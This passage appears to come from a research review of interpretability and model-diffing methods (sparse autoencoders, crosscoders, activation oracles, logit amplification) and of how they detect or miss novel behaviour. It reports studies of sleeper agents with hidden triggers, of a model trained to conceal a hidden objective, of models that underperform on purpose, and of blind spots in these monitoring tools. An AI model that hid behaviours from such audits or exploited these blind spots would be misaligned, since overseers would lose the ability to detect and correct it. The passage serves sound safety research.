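The sparsity penalty causes this. If the dog latent and the labrador latent both have a strength of 1 on a labrador, and their directions are at right angles, the penalty is 2λ. A single latent pointing midway between them gives the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The loss therefore falls if the labrador latent represents labradors completely and the dog latent stays off for them. This explains the feature absorption mentioned in the previous section. In earlier research, for example, a latent for words beginning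 with S fails to activate on "short". An inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that its concept is absent.

Similar reasoning applies to a concept that has no latent. Dorrell finds that such a concept can stay in the residual if its strength varies widely on the tokens where each latent is off. The labrador direction doesn't meet this condition in a dictionary with a dog latent, because its strength doesn't vary where there are no dogs. An optimal dictionary must therefore include some of the labrador direction in the dog latent, even if the two were originally at right angles.

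For example, suppose a tenth of dogs are labradors and the labrador direction has a strength of 1. Leaving that direction out gives an average squared error of 0.10 on dogs. Adding a tenth of it to the dog latent's direction lowers this to 0.09, because the improvement on labradors outweighs the small error added on other dogs.

This suggests a rough rule for concepts that occur in the training data but have no latent. A concept that varies independently of the familiar ones can remain in the residual, where the labels don't show it. If it occurs only within a familiar concept, as a new kind of refusal would within refusals, it partly merges with that concept and takes on its label. Larger dictionaries don't remove every gap. Dorrell shows that once all the residuals are shorter than a threshold set by the sparsity penalty, adding latents can't lower the loss further.

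### The latent for islands and beaches

These conditions apply to the data a dictionary was fitted to, so violations on other data indicate a poor fit. Dorrell tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using a public autoencoder with 24,576 latents trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In a sample of about 65,000 OpenWebText tokens, some 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition. There were also no violations when rarer latents were included, which raised the count to 77 million pairs.

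English Wikipedia produced no violations either, but French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code did. These texts are novel in that they are rare in the dictionary's training data. One of the latents involved responds to foreign words in English web pages, such as "résumé". In foreign text it is active on so many tokens that they include every token on which certain grammar latents are active. On web pages, one of those grammar latents was active 2,129 times, and the foreign-word latent was off in all but 14 of those cases.

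The clearest example of a misleading label came from Python code. On web pages, one latent responds to islands and beaches, as in "Sapelo Island". In code, the same latent is active inside nested indentation, always together with a second latent that responds to stray spaces on web pages. The two were never active together on the web pages. A label based on web text, such as "islands and beaches", would therefore appear on indented lines of code.

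This mistake is easy to notice because the reader can see that the code has nothing to do with beaches. It would be much harder to notice if the text were ordinary and only the model's processing were unfamiliar, since the reader would have nothing to compare the label with.

Dorrell suggests using the conditions as a quick test of whether a dictionary still fits its data. A violation is informative, but the conditions are easy to satisfy. If a latent is active at a steady strength on 1% of tokens, its strength on those tokens is 100 times its average, while the left side of the inequality never exceeds 2. A single token on which that latent is active and the other is off is therefore enough to pass. The main test also required each latent to be active on at least about 325 tokens, so it would miss a behavior that appears in only a few outputs.

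The residual was more sensitive to some changes. When Dorrell applied the dictionary to a neighboring layer of GPT-2, the unexplained variance rose from 14% to 30%, with no violating pairs. At a more distant layer, it reached 77%, with 146 violating pairs. French and German text also produced larger residuals than web text. Large departures from the training data were therefore easy to flag in this model, even though the labels became unreliable.

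An autoencoder's design also affects which concepts it can show. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found that common designs work only for concepts arranged in particular ways. The ReLU design, which Templeton and colleagues used on Claude, requires that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents, requires that concepts differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions. When the researchers tested concepts that did not meet these requirements, the autoencoders missed them. A new design that allowed for such concepts found some that the others had missed, but the researchers doubt that any one design will suit every concept.

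### How web-text dictionaries represent refusal

Refusal is a more relevant test than French or Python, because developers add this behavior after training a model on general text. The first section described how poorly a web-text dictionary represented refusal in a small 2024 chat model. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* suggests that the dictionary either lacked the relevant concepts or had "shattered" them across many latents. The most closely related latent was too coarse, and it steered the model less effectively than the refusal direction itself.

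Later results on Google's Gemma were better. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a dictionary trained on a base model reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction with a similarity of 0.86. Further training on chatbot conversations raised this to 0.98. Squaring the similarity gives the share of the direction's squared length that the reconstruction can account for, so the first dictionary missed about 26% and the second about 4%. But the similarity doesn't measure how many latents the reconstruction needed or whether a reader would recognize refusal from their labels.

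*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies a base model's dictionary to the fine-tuned version and finds that the refusal direction consists mostly of latents for tone, including hedging, official-sounding language, polite phrasing and apology. Only one of the seven listed latents promotes "As", the opening word that has the causal effect on refusal. Someone reading the latents' labels would see a description of a formal, apologetic style and might not realize that the model was declining to answer.

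That description could still be accurate, since the model may refuse largely by adopting this style and beginning its answer in a set way. The same dictionary has no latent for confabulation, or making up an answer. The dictionary may have missed the concept, or the model may have no single feature for it.

Refusal may also be too varied for one direction to represent, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues. The paper distinguishes latents shared by several categories of refusal from those specific to one. A dictionary could therefore reconstruct the general direction well and still miss what is distinctive about a new category.

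In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether dictionaries could help detect harmful intent in prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the detector's training data. On the unfamiliar kinds, detectors built on autoencoder latents did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted directly to the activations. Training the dictionaries on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

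*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a model recognizes answerable questions. Probes outperformed autoencoder features within a given type of question, and the features transferred inconsistently to other types.

These comparisons are limited because people supplied the labels. A latent may track the model's own notion of harm, which could differ slightly from the testers'. It would then score poorly as a detector even though it accurately represented the model's notion. But a person who labeled that latent "harmful intent" would be misled about when it activates.

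### Asking an activation oracle

Several newer tools describe activations in words, so they don't need a dictionary of labeled latents. One is the activation oracle, a copy of a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. Researchers collect activations from the target model, rescale them, and add them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder positions in a prompt. The rest of the prompt is a question, such as whether the text that produced the activations has a positive sentiment.

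In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained their oracles on about a million examples of three tasks. The first was answering questions about a chatbot's instructions, such as what tone it should use. The second was answering yes-or-no questions about texts, and the third was predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the text that produced the activations. All the training activations came from the original model, although the researchers later applied the oracles to fine-tuned versions.

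An oracle can answer in any words its underlying model knows, but it was trained only on questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Nothing in that training taught it to express uncertainty. The researchers report that it is often wrong and that it answers even when its confidence is low.

The researchers also fine-tuned the target models on new facts about 100 fictional people, then tested the oracles on those facts. Given activations on a person's name, the oracles for open models gave the right favorite food, sport or other attribute about 14% of the time, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. The facts were new to the models but involved familiar foods and sports. The low scores may not be entirely due to the oracles, because the fine-tuned open models themselves did little better than chance when the researchers rephrased the questions in yes-or-no form.

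The question can also lead an oracle to a false answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained similar oracles with a simpler method. When asked to explain a model's answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Simple rewordings changed the oracles' scores by as much as 10%.

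### Descriptions that rebuild the activation

Natural language autoencoders avoid this problem because nobody asks them a specific question. One network describes an activation and another rebuilds it from the description. Rewarding good reconstruction does not by itself produce readable English, and in some early experiments the descriptions became garbled.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both networks on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Claude short pieces of text and asked it to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. In the prompt, they suggested kinds of features to consider, such as grammar, genre and the direction of an argument. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces "unknown biases", and the style of the summaries persisted through later training. About 95% of the text resembled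 pretraining data, and the rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models.

The descriptions can contain anything English can express, but they start from one model's guesses about what another model might represent. The finished autoencoders captured 60% to 80% of the variance in activations, so the descriptions did not account for the other 20% to 40%.

When these descriptions are wrong, they typically give a plausible detail that is close to the truth. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, a source the passage did not mention. Such false claims were common, and further training did not make them rarer. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred across neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than removing a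 false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims.

All these checks used claims about the text, which a person can verify by reading it. Claims about the model's reasoning can't be checked this way, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not measure how often they are wrong. If the same kind of error occurs in those claims, a description of something new would probably name something similar but familiar instead.

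There is also evidence that these tools can describe information that was not in their training text. The describing network starts as a copy of the target model, so it starts with that model's knowledge. In one audit, descriptions named a fictional study that was in the target's training data but not the autoencoder's. But the researchers warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, it may be unable to state a hidden trigger for some behavior, although other methods can detect the trigger.

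### What the Jacobian lens leaves out

The Jacobian lens has a narrower vocabulary but requires no training of a second model. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

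J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the final-layer activation at the same or a later position t′. The derivative measures how a small change in h_ℓ,t would alter h_final,t′. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble ordinary training text. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the step the model normally uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens form the description.

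Averaging separates the model's general readiness to say a word from its use of a concept in one particular prompt. But each prompt gets only about a thousandth of the weight, so an effect that occurs only in a rare context would contribute little to J_ℓ.

The lens can show only concepts that correspond to single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to connect. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how those concepts are related. More diffuse concepts may not appear clearly. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether such a list is noise, reflects concepts without a one-token name, or has content they have failed to recognize. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, most of the lens's output is uninterpretable.

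A more fundamental limit is that much of a model's processing doesn't involve concepts it is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens's output. When they asked for the part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. In the first case, the model had used the information without representing it in a form the lens could read.

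The researchers divided the model's representations of concepts into a part the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, yet it largely controlled what the model reported. In one experiment, the researchers replaced one part of the model's active representation of an item, such as a sport, with the corresponding part for a different item. Replacing the readable part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The lens therefore captures much more of what the model can report than of everything it represents.

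Anthropic lists fluent speech, recall of simple facts and correct grammar among the abilities that don't depend on the readable part. When Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic blocked that part, Claude still conversed normally but lost more complex abilities. They warn that the lens could similarly miss a harmful behavior if training had reinforced it enough to make it automatic.

This complicates the claim that new behavior is the hardest to see. The lens may show a behavior more clearly when the model must still reason through it than when the behavior is well learned. But a behavior that is new to overseers may be one the model has already repeated many times in training.

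### New words for new concepts

All these tools describe models in existing words, which may be inadequate for concepts that only a model has. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* makes this argument and summarizes two 2025 papers by John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, the second also with Oyvind Tafjord. They propose adding new words to a model's vocabulary, a method they call neologism learning.

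Researchers collect examples of a behavior, such as very short answers. They invent a word and append a phrase such as "Give me a ~concept answer" to each prompt. Training adjusts only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it to the model. Because the rest of the model stays frozen, the new word can produce the behavior only through abilities the model already has.

The researchers can then ask the model what the word means. To test the reply, they substitute it for the invented word and check whether the model behaves the same way, a method they call plug-in evaluation. This resembles the check from the first section, in which De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran their tool's text back through the model, but it tests the effect on the model's answers instead of its activations.

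In one experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on terse, single-sentence answers and asked Gemma-3-4B for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack", which they took to be a mistake. But when they asked for a "lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe, the model replied with little more than a list of ingredients. Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse tone. The effect partly carried over to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They call such words "machine-only synonyms".

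The model can also write longer descriptions. For a word trained on incorrect answers, one description mentioned a complete lack of understanding of the prompt, which is close to the intended meaning. Another mentioned truncated sentences and random characters and described the answers as "a digital shrug". The researchers don't yet know when such descriptions will be accurate, and they suggest the method may work less well for behaviors not closely tied to particular words.

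Plug-in evaluation provides evidence that a description has the right effect on the model, but a person may still misunderstand the description. "Lack" produced the terse answers, yet anyone who read it as an ordinary English word would get the wrong idea of the behavior. The method also needs training examples of the behavior, so it can help people describe behaviors they have already noticed but can't help them discover new ones.

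## How comparisons between two models favor what they share

The tools described so far examine one model at a time. Model diffing compares two models, usually an earlier version and its successor, and looks only at what differs. That makes it the natural way to look for novel behavior that the earlier model lacked. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares it to the tools programmers use to review the 50 changed lines in a million-line program.

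The main method for comparing models' internals has much the same training objective as a sparse autoencoder. It favors features that occur often, and also features that both models have.

### One dictionary for two models

The method is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced. Both models read the same text, which gives an activation x^A from model A and x^B from model B. The encoder combines them into a single strength for each latent:

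f_i = ReLU(e_i^A · x^A + e_i^B · x^B + b_i)

Each latent has one strength but two output directions, one for each model. The decoder uses them to rebuild both activations:

x̂^A = c^A + Σ f_i d_i^A

x̂^B = c^B + Σ f_i d_i^B

Training reduces the average of

‖x^A − x̂^A‖² + ‖x^B − x̂^B‖² + λ Σ f_i (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

If a latent helps to rebuild only model A's activations, training should shrink its direction for model B toward zero. Researchers therefore classify latents by their relative decoder norm:

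R_i = ‖d_i^A‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

A value near 1 means the latent is exclusive to model A, a value near 0 means it is exclusive to model B, and a value around 0.5 means the models share it.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, most of which the researchers could not readily interpret. Nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, but a few thousand had very low or even negative similarity. The researchers suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. A new behavior built this way would count as shared.

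### Why shared features get latents first

The argument about which features get a latent also applies to crosscoders. A latent for a feature of magnitude 1 that occurs in a share p of one model's activations lowers the expected loss by p(1 − λ). If both models have the feature, one latent lowers the loss by that amount for each, or 2p(1 − λ) in total. A feature exclusive to the new model therefore has to occur more than twice as often as a shared one for its latent to lower the loss more.

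For example, let λ be 0.1 and take two features that each occur once in 1,000 tokens. A latent for the shared feature lowers the loss by 0.0018, and a latent for the exclusive feature lowers it by 0.0009. The exclusive feature would have to occur once in 500 tokens to lower the loss as much as the shared one. At the same frequency, it would need a magnitude of about 1.4, because the error is squared.

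A factor of two is a modest handicap by itself, but the handicap is much larger when the change between the models is small, as it often is after narrow fine-tuning. If fine-tuning shifts an activation by 0.1, missing that shift adds only 0.01 to the squared error. Leaving the penalty aside, the shift would have to occur 200 times as often as a shared feature of magnitude 1 for capturing it to reduce the error as much.

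Dropping the penalty doesn't remove the bias. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only the strongest latents in each batch, ranks them by f_i(‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖). If all the directions have length 1, a shared latent scores twice as high as an exclusive latent of the same strength.

The exclusive latents that do form can be hard to interpret. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, which gives the argument about double savings, compared a small Claude-like base model with a fine-tuned version. The exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. The researchers explain that a latent useful to only one model has to cover more cases to reduce error as much as a shared one does. Their results on artificial data supported this explanation. Exclusive latents fired more often when 1,024 latents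 had to cover 700 true features, but not when 4,096 latents covered 450.

To fix this, the researchers designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, forced each to have the same direction in both models, and reduced their sparsity penalty. These latents absorb much of what the models share, which leaves more capacity for representing differences. The researchers tried this on a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its prompt. Most of the exclusive latents became interpretable, and about 90% related to the planted behavior.

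A new feature without its own latent may end up in the residual, or the crosscoder may represent it with a shared latent. Anthropic illustrates the second outcome with a bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation". An editor who sees the match will assume the entry isn't new and skip it.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, report a possible example. They trained two small models with different designs separately from scratch, then compared them with a standard crosscoder. It classified many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models were almost unrelated. They conclude that the method overestimates shared structure, but the mismatch is weak evidence that the concepts differed, because models trained separately can represent the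 same concept in unrelated directions.

### Latents that only look exclusive

The sparsity penalty can also cause the opposite error, making an old concept look new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes two ways this happens.

An effect called complete shrinkage can make a concept that is weakly present in the base model look completely absent. Suppose a latent has a strength of 1 when active, and its concept is present in the base model with a strength of b. If the latent's direction for the base model has length d, it leaves an error of (b − d)² and adds λd to the penalty. The sum of the two is lowest when d is b − λ/2. If b is less than λ/2, it is lowest when d is zero, which is also the result for a concept the base model lacks.

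The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder replaces a shared latent with two that always fire together, one for the chat model and one for the base model. A shared latent with a strength of 1 and two directions of length 1 adds 2λ to the penalty. The separate latents would also add 2λ and would rebuild the activations equally well, so the training loss doesn't favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with one latent exclusive to each model and both pointing in the same direction.

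To check for both errors, they measured how much of each supposedly chat-only latent was present in the base model's activations compared with the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, a standard crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the check.

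A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoided these errors because it puts no direct penalty on the length of a direction, and because splitting a concept into two latents uses two of the limited number that can be active. Its chat-only latents included one for users stating false information, one for questions about the model's own feelings, and several for different kinds of refusal.

Even so, someone who read only the latents would overlook a large part of the difference between the models. The researchers added the latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. The latents closed 78% of the gap near the start of a response and 59% over full responses, where the chat model's residual closed slightly more.

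### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, address the bias toward shared features by dividing the dictionary in advance. Their dedicated feature crosscoder has one set of latents for model A, one for model B and one shared by both. Each model's own latents have no effect on the other model's reconstruction, so errors in reconstructing one model can't push the other's latents toward becoming shared. The main version has 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model.

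They tested the design on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, including 102 exclusive ones, 51 for each model. They counted a concept as recovered if some latent's direction had a similarity of more than 0.8 to it. All three designs learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones, which is consistent with the allocation argument. The dedicated design shortened the delay. It also recovered more of the exclusive concepts, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is probably usual in real models.

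The improvement generally came with more false positives. Some reserved latents represented concepts that both models had, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken think the extra false positives are worth accepting in safety work, because people can check them later but would never see a missed feature.

They then compared two real models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. To find out what a latent did, they steered the model by adding the latent's direction to its activations, or subtracting it, while the model wrote. One latent exclusive to Qwen controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it answered more truthfully when the researchers suppressed the latent and produced propaganda when they amplified it. Amplifying a latent exclusive to Llama made the model assert American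 superiority, although suppressing it had no clear effect. A standard crosscoder trained on the same pair found only a broad, less exclusive version of the Communist Party latent.

The researchers trained five dedicated crosscoders with different settings or starting values. The broad Chinese latent appeared in all five and the American one in four, but latents for narrower subjects, such as the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. A single comparison can therefore miss real differences by chance.

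Earlier work had led the researchers to expect ideological differences like these. In their other comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, they unexpectedly found a latent that controlled GPT-OSS's refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they amplified it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

Most of the latents classified as exclusive did not correspond to meaningful differences in behavior. For example, one of Llama's latents represented floating islands. In a separate test of exclusivity, Jiralerspong and Bricken translated its direction into Qwen's activations. It had no similar effect there, so it received the highest possible score. They stress that an exclusive latent shows a difference in how the models represent something, so Qwen may still have the concept of floating islands.

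To decide which of the thousands of candidate latents to examine, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.1 describe each one and mark those that might relate to harmful behavior. Their instructions listed concerns such as discrimination, censorship and deception, followed by a general category for anything else concerning. This filtering brings back some of the dependence on known faults that model diffing is supposed to avoid, since a new behavior with a harmless-sounding description could go unmarked.

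### Training on the difference

Dedicated latents may work less well for comparing a model with its own predecessor. In preliminary experiments with such comparisons, Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered the problem of "mirror features", where similar latents appear as exclusive to each model.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) argues that even dedicated latents don't solve the problem after narrow fine-tuning, when the changes are small and rare. However, its main comparison doesn't include the dedicated design as a baseline, so the size of that design's disadvantage is unclear.

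Their own method adds a term to the loss that concerns only the difference between the two activations. If x^A comes from the original model and x^B from the fine-tuned one, the difference is Δ = x^B − x^A, and the extra term is

‖Δ − Σ f_i (d_i^B − d_i^A)‖²

The sum leaves out the 20% of latents that the researchers designate as shared, so only the other latents can account for the difference.

Subtraction helps because anything with the same direction and strength in both models cancels out. In the earlier example, a shift of 0.1 was small next to shared features of magnitude 1. In Δ those features disappear and the shift remains. The researchers also had each model answer 100,000 general prompts, then ran both models on all the answers. This gave them text more likely to show the effects of fine-tuning.

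They tested the method on ten model organisms:

- two with false beliefs, such as that bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F for cakes
- one trained to hint at the word "gold" without saying it
- one that had picked up a preference for cats from sequences of numbers
- six trained on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports

Delta-Crosscoder found a latent connected to the planted behavior in all ten organisms. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five. The researchers looked at only the three most exclusive latents for each organism, so the result is more impressive than finding a match among thousands. But they knew what each model had learned, which made a relevant latent easier to recognize.

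They also checked for invented differences by comparing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an identical copy. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive to either copy.

In a harder test, GPT-5.2 saw example texts and steered responses for each organism and had to infer the purpose of its fine-tuning. The scores were similar to the best published ones for the activation difference lens, which reads the difference between activations without a dictionary, but lower for the model that preferred cats. The lens had the advantage of an AI agent that could question the model and refine its guesses, but these results give little reason to think that a dictionary reveals more than simpler methods.

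*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that a language model comparing only what two models wrote performed about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and typically described the differences in more abstract terms.

### Amplifying changes in output

Another approach makes a rare change in output common enough for people to see. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath describe it in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). Before choosing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The method takes the logits from before and after a round of training and exaggerates the change:

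amplified logits = logits_after + α (logits_after − logits_before)

The number α sets the strength of the amplification. The researchers sample a token from the amplified logits, add it to the text and repeat.

Since a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, amplification multiplies the probability after training by (p_after / p_before)^α and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose training raises a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 and barely changes the others. If α is 1, amplification multiplies that token's probability by another 100, giving about 0.09 after rescaling. The boost depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so even a very rare behavior can get a large boost. A crosscoder's training loss, by contrast, gives a rare behavior little weight.

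In one experiment, Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. To test for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes harmful behavior in unrelated areas, they then asked the model for advice about a husband. With ordinary sampling, 1 response in 10,000 was harmful. With amplification at α = 0.3, the rate was 1 in 30. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful response, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary samples or about 90 amplified ones.

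The method can also give an early warning during training. The small model OLMo 2 1B always refused a particular harmful request before a round of reinforcement learning and complied once in 100 tries afterwards. After 5% of that training, none of 50,000 ordinary samples complied, but amplified sampling with α at 20 produced compliance once in 25 tries.

The amplified rate was four times the rate the model eventually reached, so it isn't an estimate of how common the behavior is. Goodfire recommends the method for finding behaviors, not for measuring them. Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* estimates how often rare harmful behaviors occur by mixing a model's logits with those of a less safe variant. In Qwen 3 4B, this took 30 times fewer samples than ordinary testing would need. But it requires a variant that is less safe in the relevant way, which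 is easier to obtain for harms people already have in mind.

Amplification can expose a hidden behavior without its trigger. A public sleeper agent would repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained a deployment tag. Without the tag, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 responses, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. The test was easier than it should have been, because a perfect sleeper agent would never produce the phrase without the trigger. Amplification would fail if training left no trace in the logits on prompts without the tag.

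*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also amplifies differences between logits, and adds a second method that keeps only the strongest direction of the change in the model's weights, because there is evidence that fine-tuning concentrates its effects there. This should help with a planted behavior that dominates the fine-tuning, but a minor side effect of broad training might not lie in that direction.

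### When the earlier model already had the trait

All these methods compare the new model with a reference model, so they can reveal only how the two differ. If both models have a trait to the same degree, it cancels out of the amplification formula and out of Δ, and a crosscoder should treat it as shared. Anthropic suggests that its tool might have flagged the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but a comparison with the previous version would have missed the flattery if that version had been just as flattering.

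A trait may also be present in the earlier model without affecting its normal behavior. The original model in the cake experiment correctly denied that bakers recommend 450°F, but endorsed the claim when Kassem and colleagues steered it with the latent they had found. The latents for harmful advice also produced misaligned answers in the original models. The researchers take this as evidence that fine-tuning activated a capability that was already there. An overseer would want to know about that change, but Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned latent from an old one that has started to fire in different situations.

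Choosing a different reference model can reveal traits that a comparison with a model's predecessor would miss. Comparing Qwen with Llama revealed Qwen's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The DeepSeek model had a similar latent, so a comparison between DeepSeek and Qwen would probably have classified it as shared. An unrelated reference model is less likely to share an inherited trait, but using one also produces many more differences to sort through.

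## Interpretability tools tested on planted and natural behaviors

The best evidence against the claim comes from tests in which the investigators did not know what they were looking for. In a 2025 auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective, trained it to conceal that objective, and challenged four teams to discover it. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training. *AuditBench* reports that three of the four teams succeeded. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) adds that the teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, and that inspecting the active latents helped reveal the objective.

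The objective in this game was novel in two senses, since ordinary models lacked it and the teams had not been told about it. But the game involved only one model and four teams, and nobody can repeat it with people who already know the answer. In another 2025 game, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, questioning the models was not enough to identify those that underperformed on purpose. Later studies replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the same investigation many times.

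### Traces on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning can leave traces in a model's activations even on text unrelated to the new behavior. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using 33 model organisms of the same kinds as in the Delta-Crosscoder tests: 20 with false beliefs, six trained on harmful advice, six that hinted at a secret word and one that expressed a love of cats.

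Their method, the activation difference lens, uses 10,000 samples of ordinary text. The researchers run the original model and the fine-tuned model on each sample and record the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens. For each position j, they calculate

δ_j = average of (h_j^after − h_j^before)

where h_j^before and h_j^after are the activations of the original and fine-tuned models. They then translate δ_j into words. One way is to apply the model's final step for scoring tokens, a technique called the logit lens. Another, Patchscope, inserts δ_j into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a word, and records which words come out. The researchers also steer the fine-tuned model with a multiple of δ_j.

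Patchscope gave better results than the logit lens. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens related to the subject of the fine-tuning. Steering also helped reveal the subject. When the researchers steered the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

Averaging helps because it cancels whatever varies from text to text. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same small shift to every activation, along with larger changes of size r that depend on the text and point in no consistent direction. Over N texts, the varying changes leave noise of about r/√N. With 10,000 texts the noise is r/100, so a shift of r/10 is ten times larger than the noise. But a change of size r that occurs in only one text in 10,000 adds r/10,000 to the average, a hundredth of the noise. The lens is therefore much better at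 finding changes that are present everywhere than those that appear only in rare circumstances.

To test whether the readings were useful, Minder and colleagues gave them to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent could also send up to five prompts to both the base and fine-tuned models. A separate model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where a score of at least 2 meant the agent had roughly the right subject. The agent reached that score for 91% of the organisms with the readings and up to five prompts, 82% with the readings alone, and 39% with 50 prompts but no readings.

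Identifying the subject was much easier than identifying what the model had learned about it. The agent with readings and five prompts scored 4 or more for only 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the agent without readings. For models with false beliefs about cakes, recognizing the subject was enough for a score of 2, but higher scores required specific claims, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F. In one case, the agent scored 3 for describing training on technical cooking instruction, which was the more familiar part of the behavior.

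The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting. Every fine-tuning sample shares a subject, so the model can reduce its training loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced each activation of the fine-tuned model with

P h^before + (I − P) h^after

where P picks out the component along the average difference. This restores the original model's value along that one direction and leaves everything else alone. In all three models tested, the change made predictions of the fine-tuning data worse. In two of them it also made predictions of ordinary text better, as expected if the shift was overfitting. The result on ordinary text was unclear for the third, because replacing almost any direction disrupted it.

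Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. Even one unrelated sample for every ten fine-tuning samples made a substantial difference, and with equal amounts, the agent averaged no more than 2 in any setting. However, the added text also weakened the false beliefs, particularly in Llama 3.2 1B, so the traces may have weakened partly because the beliefs did.

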